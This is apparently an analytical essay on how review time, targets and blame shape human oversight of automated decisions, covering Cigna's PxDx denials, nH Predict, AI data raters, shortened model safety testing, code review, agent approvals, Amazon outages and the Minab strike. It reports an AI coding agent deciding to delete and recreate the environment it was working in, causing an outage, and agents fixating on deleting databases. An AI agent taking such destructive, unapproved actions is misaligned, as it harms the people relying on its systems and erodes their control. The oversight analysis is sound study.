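Accountability could improve decisions more when they take only a few seconds, such as holding a file that carries a reliable warning banner. An insurer could test this by planting some errors with visible warning signs and others that only a full reading would reveal. If accountability helped reviewers catch the first kind but not the second, harsher penalties would not substitute for more review time.

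## Recorded review times in insurance and public administration

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The article came from a joint investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Cigna says the figure is inaccurate, and no court has yet decided who is right.

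### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

The system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". After treating a patient, a doctor bills Cigna with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Software checks the diagnosis against a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If the diagnosis is on the list, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who signs the denial. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without opening any patient's file, and one said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

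Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, told the reporters that a denial normally passed through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests than to question them. PxDx greatly reduced the cost of a denial. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the system, having previously paid every claim for it without review. Its staff estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. They also warned of "a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test.

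This differs from the pattern Woods describes, in which software takes over part of a job and managers raise the caseload. Nobody had been reviewing the nerve tests carefully before. The software created a new kind of refusal, which needed a doctor's signature because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

### Where the 1.2 seconds comes from

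In a follow-up article in May 2023, ProPublica attributed the average to internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. Neither article gives the calculation. If the average is total review time divided by the number of denials, 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each add up to 100 hours of work, shared among all the doctors over two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that time, which would have taken about 40 hours, or about an hour per working day.

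The figure of 1.2 seconds per claim doesn't match a live counter in the original article, which showed how many claims Cigna's doctors could have denied while the reader was on the page. In a copy of Rucker and colleagues' article submitted to the North Dakota legislature, the counter shows 6,618 claims after 1 hour, 31 minutes and 55 seconds. That is 1.2 claims per second, but at 1.2 seconds per claim the total would have been about 4,600. Someone probably inverted the number when programming the counter, but only the spreadsheets could confirm which rate is correct.

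Like the claims reviewer, the doctors could have divided their time unevenly. Ten seconds for 50 denials is 0.2 seconds each, a sixth of the reported average. The doctors might have spent 0.2 seconds on 99 of every 100 claims and about 100 seconds on the other, which would mean they examined about 3,000 claims closely. Or they might have spent a minute scanning each list of 50. If the reported average is right, they cannot have read the medical records for more than a small fraction of the claims.

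### Cigna's reply

When ProPublica asked whether PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna called that description incorrect. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx was ordinary software rather than artificial intelligence or an algorithm. According to a longer statement from Cigna, the company uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims automatically, and uses it to refuse less than 1% of all the claims it receives. The patient has already had the treatment by then, and the doctor can resubmit a refused claim with a different diagnosis code.

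Cigna also says that its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but Muney had told the reporters that no doctor or nurse did. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna's lawyers (2025) said the review covers the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. They called the 1.2-second average inaccurate but did not give another figure.

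Even if these cases were easy, Cigna's letters gave patients reason to think that a doctor had considered their case. The letters said that a test was "not medically necessary", and a medical director signed them. The best argument for Cigna is that the average review was short because the task was simple. If the only question is whether a diagnosis is on a list, the software has already checked, and a doctor would add nothing by thinking about it for ten minutes.

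Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these letters after a $350 blood test confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer sided with him seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The first doctor's haste can't fully explain the error, because the second doctor reached the same conclusion. Cigna's criteria, or the second doctor's reading of them, were also at fault.

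Appeals are a poor guide to how often such errors occur. The chair of a congressional committee pointed out that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans for older and disabled people, appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval and won about 80% of those appeals. Those refusals did not go through PxDx, for which Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If 50 out of 1,000 patients appeal, 40 win, and the appeals are decided correctly, then at least 40 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong and at least 10 were right. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 99%. To narrow that range, independent doctors would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody challenged.

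### Who faces blame in the Cigna case

The reporters named three medical directors and published the number of claims each had denied. They also traced the system to the executives who designed and approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator told them that if medical directors were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output, the *medical director* would have difficulty complying with state law. The operators have so far taken some of the public blame, but the patients who sued in federal court in California in July 2023 named only Cigna companies as defendants.

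The patients allege that Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and that Cigna left the decision to software. Cigna replied that a medical director signed every denial. The judge rejected Cigna's reading of the plans in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), writing that the promise could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

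That ruling interpreted the plans and made no finding about what the doctors did. At that stage of a case, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The judge did examine evidence on one factual question, whether PxDx had processed the plaintiffs' claims. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for three of the six plaintiffs. The plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary, so the judge found that PxDx had not processed those three people's claims. He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' demand for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

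Two claims survived, one for breach of Cigna's duty to run the plans according to their terms and one for unfair competition under California law. The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), filed on 12 August, removed one of the three remaining plaintiffs. Only one of the other two still has a claim under California law.

According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. The two sides had scheduled questioning of the last company representative for 13 to 15 October. They asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to request to represent everyone whose claims PxDx had denied. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut, and the lawyers in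 both are sharing the questioning of Cigna's witnesses. Lawyers could therefore properly examine the spreadsheets and question the people who compiled them, which newspaper readers and patients have not been able to do.

### Four minutes for harder decisions

In a statement read out in a PBS interview (Rogin, Young and Fuisz, 2023, *How algorithms are being used to deny health insurance claims in bulk*), Cigna also argued that automation leaves doctors more time for complex reviews. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, obtained other Cigna records that show how much time that was. These spreadsheets, from January and February 2022, listed a "handle time" for each type of task: four minutes for advance approval of a treatment, two to five minutes for most drug requests and four and a half minutes for hospital discharge decisions.

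Nurses, not software, made the recommendations in these reviews, so the records are evidence of how fast doctors worked, not of how much they trusted machines. Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna for more than 15 years, said the handle times were the most a doctor should spend on a case. Cigna said they were the average time its doctors took. The difference may matter less than it seems, because the average will fall if managers press everyone slower than average to speed up and then recalculate it. For example, three doctors who take three, four and five minutes average four. Once the slowest gets down to four, the average is 3 minutes 40 seconds, and two of the three are now slower than average. Neither Day nor Cigna described such a recalculation, but it is one way Rasmussen's drift could happen without anyone ordering it.

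The spreadsheets also gave each doctor a percentage score. Rucker and Armstrong worked out a formula for it:

score = (cases handled × minutes allotted per case) / minutes worked

For doctors who handle several types of case, the formula multiplies the number of cases of each type by the time allotted to that type, then adds the results. It exactly reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the rest. Cigna said that both the formula and the reporters' copy of the spreadsheet might be inaccurate, but would not say how.

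If a doctor completes 60 approvals in an eight-hour day, and each is credited as four minutes of work, her score is 60 × 4 / 480, or 50%. In October 2020 Cigna demanded 70% of Day, which would require 84 such approvals a day, at about 5 minutes 40 seconds each. Cigna put Day on a performance improvement plan and told her that she could lose her job if she failed it. Her supervisor had written in 2019 that transaction volume was a factor in pay rises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna denies that pay depended on handle times. It says that it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing, though managers might discuss the figure with a doctor whose pace differed greatly from that of colleagues doing similar work.

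Day's case is better evidence than the 1.2-second average that reviewers could be penalized for taking longer, because it includes emails and a recorded call as well as her recollections. It also suggests that extra minutes could help reviewers catch errors. Day found a newborn's request filed under the mother's name, a refused neck scan that should have been a hip scan, and a patient with toenail fungus whom Cigna had recorded as having a sexually transmitted disease. But she chose which errors to tell the reporters about, and nobody has counted how many her faster colleagues caught. Day asked how often medical directors' decisions were overturned on appeal, but said nobody would tell her. She was never dismissed, and retired in 2022.

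At Cigna's pace of four minutes each, the 300,000 PxDx denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 63 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna sent its spreadsheet to more than 70 doctors. Muney was therefore probably right that reviewing each denial by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors, although Cigna could also have gone back to paying for the tests.

A longer average review time would not prove that the doctors were thorough. A log of how long a file stays open counts phone calls and lunch breaks as review time. A doctor with a slow computer could also spend four minutes pasting a nurse's wording into a letter.

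### Targets for staying close to a prediction

An institution can restrict an operator's judgement without limiting their time. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported an example in the health news outlet STAT in November 2023. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, managed the care of Medicare Advantage patients after they left hospital. It used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how many days each patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. According to Ross and Herman, managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction, after earlier allowing 3%.

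The estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota that month. They alleged that the company used the nH Predict algorithm to override doctors, disciplined employees who departed from its predictions, and knew that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. UnitedHealth replied that the suit had no merit. It said nH Predict was a guide to the care a patient might need and that the company did not use it to make coverage decisions.

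In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two claims based on the insurance contract to proceed because the policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. As in the California case, the judge ruled only on the allegations, so the ruling did not establish that the algorithm had made any decision or that the 1% target existed.

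If the 1% target did exist, it would have left case managers almost no room to disagree with the predicted stay. For a patient predicted to stay 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target instead applied to a case manager's average, 40 such patients would have 680 predicted days between them and a margin of 6.8 days. One patient who caught an infection and needed ten more days would exceed that margin, and the case manager would have to cut days from other patients' stays to get back within the target. More time to review each file would not have given the case manager more freedom to act on what was in it.

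An employer might have a good reason for such a target, since patients can stay in nursing homes too long as well as too briefly, and some case managers may be far more generous than others for no medical reason. But if staff must keep stays within 1% of the algorithm's predictions, actual stays will match the predictions whether or not they were any good, so they can't be used to check the algorithm. A company could instead track how far stays differ from the predictions without setting a limit, and ask another clinician to look at the reasons for the largest differences.

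### Overrides in public offices

In 2014 Poland introduced a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Job-centre clerks were supposed to make the final decision. Jędrzej Niklas, writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2019, reported that clerks changed the computer's choice in fewer than one case in 100. The reasons he gave included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. Such a low rate would be reasonable only if the scores were almost always right, which seems unlikely when they were based on a questionnaire about people's lives. But it is impossible to tell from the rate which of the three reasons mattered most, and more time would have helped only with the first.

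The British Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends cases for officials to act on. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it through a freedom of information request. In November 2024, the Guardian reported that, according to a training manual, officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but could accept one by clicking a button, without giving a reason. The Home Office said the tool followed fixed rules to help prioritise work and that a person remained responsible for each decision.

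Suppose that an official can accept a recommendation in five seconds but needs three minutes to write the explanation required to reject one. Rejecting ten in a day then adds half an hour of work, and an official with a daily quota has to take that time from other cases. Two former Cigna doctors described a similar imbalance, in which denying a request was quicker than approving it because nurses had already drafted the wording for the denial. Cigna disputes this and says that denials take longer because they need a deeper review.

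Asking officials to explain why they reject the tool's recommendation is sensible, since the explanations can help engineers correct the tool and can discourage arbitrary decisions. But disagreeing with the tool takes longer than agreeing, because only rejections need an explanation. The Home Office could also ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances, and allow time for both kinds of explanation when it sets the caseload.

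## Review time and blame inside AI and software companies

AI and software companies also depend on people to check what automated systems produce. The evidence about this work varies in quality. One software company gave researchers more than two years of its code-review records, but most of what is known about paid raters and safety testers comes from their own accounts, often reported in the press.

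### Raters paid by the estimated minute

Many of the people who rate and correct AI models' answers work for contractors rather than for the companies that own the models. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 such workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them, from April to July 2025. AWU-CWA is a union for workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its contractors, and TechEquity is an advocacy group.

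Of the workers surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One rater at the contractor Telus described having five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. If the rater took ten minutes, Telus paid for five. Other Telus workers reported earning about $14 an hour. At that wage, a rater who takes ten minutes on a five-minute task earns about $7 an hour. Raters lose this money immediately, whereas a claims reviewer who slows down risks a poor appraisal months later.

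A former worker for Outlier, a platform for this kind of work, described a harsher rule. Some tasks expired after an hour, and anyone who hadn't finished earned nothing. On another project, the worker had two hours to make an AI system misbehave and earned nothing if it didn't. Such a rule could also distort the results, because testers are paid only if they report a break, even though two hours of honest effort without one also reveals something useful about the system.

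More than 60% of raters said they had skipped tasks or passed them on because the estimated time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week, which counts against the claim that they had no alternative. But skipping a task may cost them money, since 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when there were none. Skipping could also affect the AI system, because if raters mostly skip the longest answers, the company will get the fewest ratings of the answers that most need a careful reader.

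Competition between contractors can add to the pressure. A worker at the contractor Digitive recalled the man in charge of Google rating projects telling staff, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". He explained that they had not yet secured the project.

Some workers also described having to answer for a machine's mistakes. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, said it felt as if her colleagues spent a quarter of their day responding to complaints about errors. The client wanted them to prove that its own AI tool had introduced the errors, so they had to search old versions of the text. They had to fix the errors even when they could prove it.

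The survey can't show how common these conditions are, because it reached workers through social media and their own networks, where people with grievances may have been more likely to respond. The union also has an interest in the results. In the Alphabet Workers Union's press release *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), the union's president called on data workers to organise. But the complaints are not new. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which people rating Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes per task.

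### Safety testing before release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety-testing new models from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called this reckless. Both articles relay the same Financial Times story, so they count as one piece of evidence about OpenAI's practice at that time. Asked about the story by a journalist, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

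The number of days is only a rough measure of how much testing a company does. A company could make up for a shorter period by hiring more testers or running more automated tests at once. But according to the Financial Times's sources, OpenAI had cut resources as well as time.

A clean result from a short test shows less than one from a long test. Suppose a tester tries *n* times to make a model do something dangerous and never succeeds. If the true chance of success on each try is *p*, the probability of failing every time is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. After 300 failed tries in a five-day week, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the chance per try is below about 1%. Six months at the same pace, or 130 working days, would allow 7,800 tries, and if they all failed, the limit would drop to about 0.04%.

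These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, whereas real testers learn as they go. If testers need three weeks to understand a model well enough to find its worst weakness, they will miss it in a five-day test no matter how many tries they make.

Safety testers usually advise on a release rather than approve it, so they have less formal responsibility than the claims reviewer. But if the model later causes harm, the company can cite their report as proof that someone tested it. Testers can guard against this by stating in the report how many days they had and what they didn't have time to test. This would also stop executives from claiming they didn't know the testing was limited.

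### Reviewing twice as much code

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed the engineering staff a goal of using AI to double productivity within 12 months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague usually reviews before the author merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

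In April 2026 the average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2 a month. These figures cover the 564 developers with at least three active months, and the increase includes the effects of changes other than AI. To estimate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, adjusting for changes that affected all the developers in the same month. Their main estimate is that developers wrote 1.46 times as many pull requests because of AI.

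The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the earlier level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reviewers commented on 39% of pull requests before the change and 21% after it.

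The percentages alone give a misleading picture because the total had more than tripled. If they cover the same periods as the growth figure, then for every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 in April 2026, divided roughly as follows:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
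| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

By this calculation, reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold. He and colleagues also found that the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving about twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a roughly fixed amount of time for careful reading, and they either approved the extra pull requests quickly or didn't review them at all.

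This fits the pattern Woods described, in which a new tool leads to a higher tempo, except that here an executive asked for the higher tempo in writing. The target counted merged changes but did not measure review. The company's monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and had nothing to add, so silent approval doesn't prove rubber-stamping. Half of all pull requests already got a silent approval before the target. The records also don't include how long anyone spent reading. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those written with AI received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Some reviewers were evidently still engaging with these changes,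 though much of the extra time may have been spent waiting.

It is also unclear whether the code got worse. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it drifted down from 91% to 85%. They point out that it is a poor measure of quality, because a more lenient review lets more code through. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the week after merging AI-written code, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. They seem to have been busier in general, not only with repairs.

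He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out defects and maintenance problems that these measures miss. If the AI reviewers catch most of what people used to catch, the company may have lost little by cutting human review. It could check whether they do by planting faults.

The silent approvals carry the greatest risk of unfair blame, because each puts a reviewer's name on a change they may have barely read. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval instead of human review. Nobody can blame a colleague for approving those, though the author of the change may still have to answer for it. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output.

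### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent carries out a series of actions by itself, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. One common safeguard is to make it ask a person before each action. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers against this in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, because sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals". It recommends letting agents read data freely, asking one person to approve minor changes, and applying stricter rules to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

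Suppose an agent sends a developer 200 approval requests a day, and the developer spends ten seconds on each, or about 33 minutes in total. If the agent asks only about the ten riskiest actions, the developer can spend more than three minutes on each in the same time.

The AWS guidance also says that if nobody responds in time, the system should normally block the action instead of treating silence as consent. It says reviewers should see the agent's reasoning and the likely consequences as well as the proposed action. Fixed rules should decide which actions are risky, because malicious text that misleads the agent could also mislead an AI model making that decision.

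AWS tells customers to log who approved each action, when the system notified that person, and when they responded. It presents such a log as a way to satisfy compliance requirements, but an approver's name doesn't show how carefully they reviewed the request. The times are more useful to an investigator, because someone who approved a long request four seconds after being notified can't have read it carefully.

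In an interview with the technology news site The Register, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He compared them to emergency-room staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. This is plausible, but the quoted remarks include no measurements, and studies of industrial inspectors differ on how quickly performance declines or whether it declines at all.

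Brandwine instead proposes "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which person it acted for. If his own agent wrote a script that caused an outage, he says, he would still be responsible. Hembree points out that Amazon has a commercial interest in this view, since customers can run far more agents if nobody has to approve each step.

Such a rule could be fairer than one that relies on constant approvals. Someone who has a morning to decide what an agent may do, and can refuse to switch it on, has real control over the risk. But a manager might require an engineer to use agents whose permissions another team has set. The engineer would be responsible for thousands of actions without having had even a few seconds to stop them. According to Hembree, IBM has warned that keeping a human in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". The same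 criticism would apply to end-to-end accountability whenever the accountable person can't restrict the agent.

### How Amazon explained its outages

In December 2025 an AWS service went down for 13 hours, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. The article cites a Financial Times report in which unnamed employees said that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

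Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual action.

Both accounts could be true, since the employees described what the agent did and Amazon described why it was able to do it. Amazon is right that giving anyone too much access is dangerous, whether or not they use AI, but that doesn't show that an engineer with the same access would have deleted the environment. In his interview, Brandwine described a known problem in which an agent asked to upgrade a database fixates on deleting and recreating it. He was not explaining the December outage, but his example is a reason to examine the agent as well as its permissions.

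Dekker would treat "user error" as the start of an investigation. The wrong permissions could have come from one engineer's slip, a default setting that many teams used, or a rushed deadline. Amazon's explanation does not rule out any of these, and each calls for a different remedy.

Three months later, four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document prepared for a meeting about the incidents. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code.

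Amazon's explanation of that incident exists in two versions. In the blog post as Roytburg quotes it, Amazon blamed an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In a version on Amazon's website, the company says the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have".

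The first wording suggests that Amazon should correct the wiki and change how agents use it. The second suggests limiting how far one mistake can spread, which is a system remedy even though the sentence also mentions user error. Neither mentions how long the engineer had to check the advice. According to the Financial Times, Amazon had been pushing its engineers to adopt AI tools. If most of the engineer's colleagues would have followed the same advice, the substitution test would rule out blaming the engineer.

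Accounts of what Amazon changed also conflict. CNBC obtained documents in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He said the company would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the site. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says that Amazon introduced extra reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. But Amazon told Fortune that it had not added any approval requirements for engineers using AI.

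If senior engineers did take on extra reviews, the benefit would depend on how much time they had for them. Amazon had laid off about 30,000 corporate workers since October. Roytburg mentions the layoffs alongside the outages but gives no evidence that the layoffs caused the outages.

Amazon's statements resemble Elish's moral crumple zone because they attribute the error to a person and protect the reputation of a tool that Amazon makes. But the case fits poorly in two respects, since Amazon did not publicly name an engineer and much of the coverage blamed the technology or the company rather than the user. GeekWire notes that many outlets picked up the first story as an example of the risks of AI agents.

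### Blameless incident reviews

Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, criticises Amazon's response. He argues that a company with a healthy engineering culture would accept that its AI tool had contributed to an outage and say what it was changing, whereas one with an unhealthy culture blames the human and lectures the journalist.

Many software companies have a procedure meant to produce the healthier answer, the blameless incident review, or blameless post-mortem. It starts from the same assumption as Dekker's work, that people did what seemed reasonable to them at the time. The details vary between companies, but a typical review goes like this:

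1. The people involved write down what they saw, did and expected at each point. Their employer promises not to punish them for an honest account.
2. The group asks why each action made sense and which conditions turned it into an outage.
3. It asks why tests, alarms or reviewers did not stop the problem or limit the damage.
4. It agrees on changes, gives each one an owner and a date, and shares the report with other teams.

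"Be more careful next time" does not count as a change, because it leaves the conditions unchanged. After the December outage, reviewers following this approach would ask why Kiro had such wide access, who could have noticed, and whether an agent should be able to delete an environment without a second person's approval. The promise not to punish would not protect someone who falsified the timeline.

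A group using the method can examine deadlines and staffing. Suppose a change with a silent approval brought down the website of the company that He and colleagues studied. A review of the outage would quickly show that each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests as before, and asking why would lead to the chief technology officer's email.

Whether a group reviewing a failure would address staffing or management targets depends on who attends. Engineers can tighten a permission or add an automated test within days, but they usually can't hire reviewers or withdraw an executive's target. Since every change needs an owner, they have a reason to concentrate on causes they can fix themselves.

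The absence of blame can also protect managers. Thompson's objection to the commission on the 11 September attacks applies to a finding that "review capacity was insufficient" if it doesn't record who decided on that capacity. Someone who doubles the output target without adding reviewers has time to think about that choice, unlike an engineer who makes a slip. Investigators could name that person and ask what they knew about the workload, without assuming bad faith.

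Amazon's March meeting had the advantage of being run by a senior vice president, who was better placed than most engineers to slow work down. But if the Financial Times is right about the deleted reference, the people at the meeting may have had less reason to discuss the company's own push for AI. The deletion may have had an innocent purpose, such as correcting a draft that overstated AI's role. Amazon described the meeting as a routine weekly review.

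A company could record workload in every review by adding three entries to the standard form: how many changes the approver handled that week, how long they had this one open, and how many reviewers the team had a year earlier. If several reports showed the same overload, the review group could assign the problem to a manager with a hiring budget, who would have to add reviewers, lower the output target, or explain in writing why neither was necessary.

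## Military targeting and the Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, while the monitoring group Airwars (2026) counts at least 157. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but has not published it, so outsiders can't find out how long anyone spent checking the target.

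Most of what the public knows about the checks comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The fullest account is Bloomberg's, which the Los Angeles Times ran in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Officials directly involved in the investigation described to its reporters a series of small failures and missed opportunities rather than a single disastrous decision.

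### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy base. The New York Times (2026) determined from satellite images that a fence went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes how easily anyone could have found the school online.

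The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the data to US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war. The agency's analysts had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and Iran's navy had not been a priority. At least one intelligence analyst had noticed the changes and logged remarks about them in 2019, but the system was not connected to the main targeting database, and the remarks went no further.

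The record was wrong for years before anyone set a deadline for the war, and for most of that time nobody was in a hurry. The events of late February determined only whether someone would catch the mistake in time.

### The last days before the strike

In the final days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials told Bloomberg that this left less time to finalise targets.

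Centcom's staff used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines more than 150 kinds of data and manages targets from first proposal to strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said it helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons. In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's objectives. With Maven, they did much of that work in several minutes.

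Some of Centcom's staff also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it wasn't responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. An automated check was therefore possible, though Palantir may never have promised one. If the staff relied on a check that the contract left to the government, each side could assume that the other was doing it.

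Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90%. These teams provide a further check on strikes by mapping where civilians live and suggesting less dangerous ways to attack. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, although Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* says Centcom later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. The teams' reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and no member of Centcom's team reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed the lack of review on the cuts and a separate decision to keep the team out of planning.

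In July, CNN reported that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the targeting databases that the intelligence on some Iranian targets was severely out of date, as Cohen recounts in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two sources said that the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that bypassing the warnings directly contributed to the strike on the school. According to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, CNN's sources also said that analysts had rechecked mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified.

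The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are hard to reconcile. CNN reported that the system warned people about old records, while Bloomberg reported that people trusted Maven to warn them, which suggests that they saw no warning. Perhaps the warnings did not carry over from the databases into Maven, or perhaps senior commanders saw them and junior staff did not. This matters for blame because a commander who overrode a warning knew about the risk, while an officer who saw no warning may not have.

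### What has happened since

An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. According to Cohen, analysts finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. Commanders did not order the third stage, a review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence. An official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

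Centcom has had an initial version of the investigators' report since April, but only a handful of officers are allowed to see what the people involved in the strike told investigators. Cohen's sources said that commanders still launching strikes could have used this information to avoid mistakes. The official who defended the delay said that the failures went back years and involved many layers, so they needed more study. Dekker's warning that punishing and learning interfere with each other may apply here, although the sources also suggested a simpler motive, saying that the Pentagon was "in damage control".

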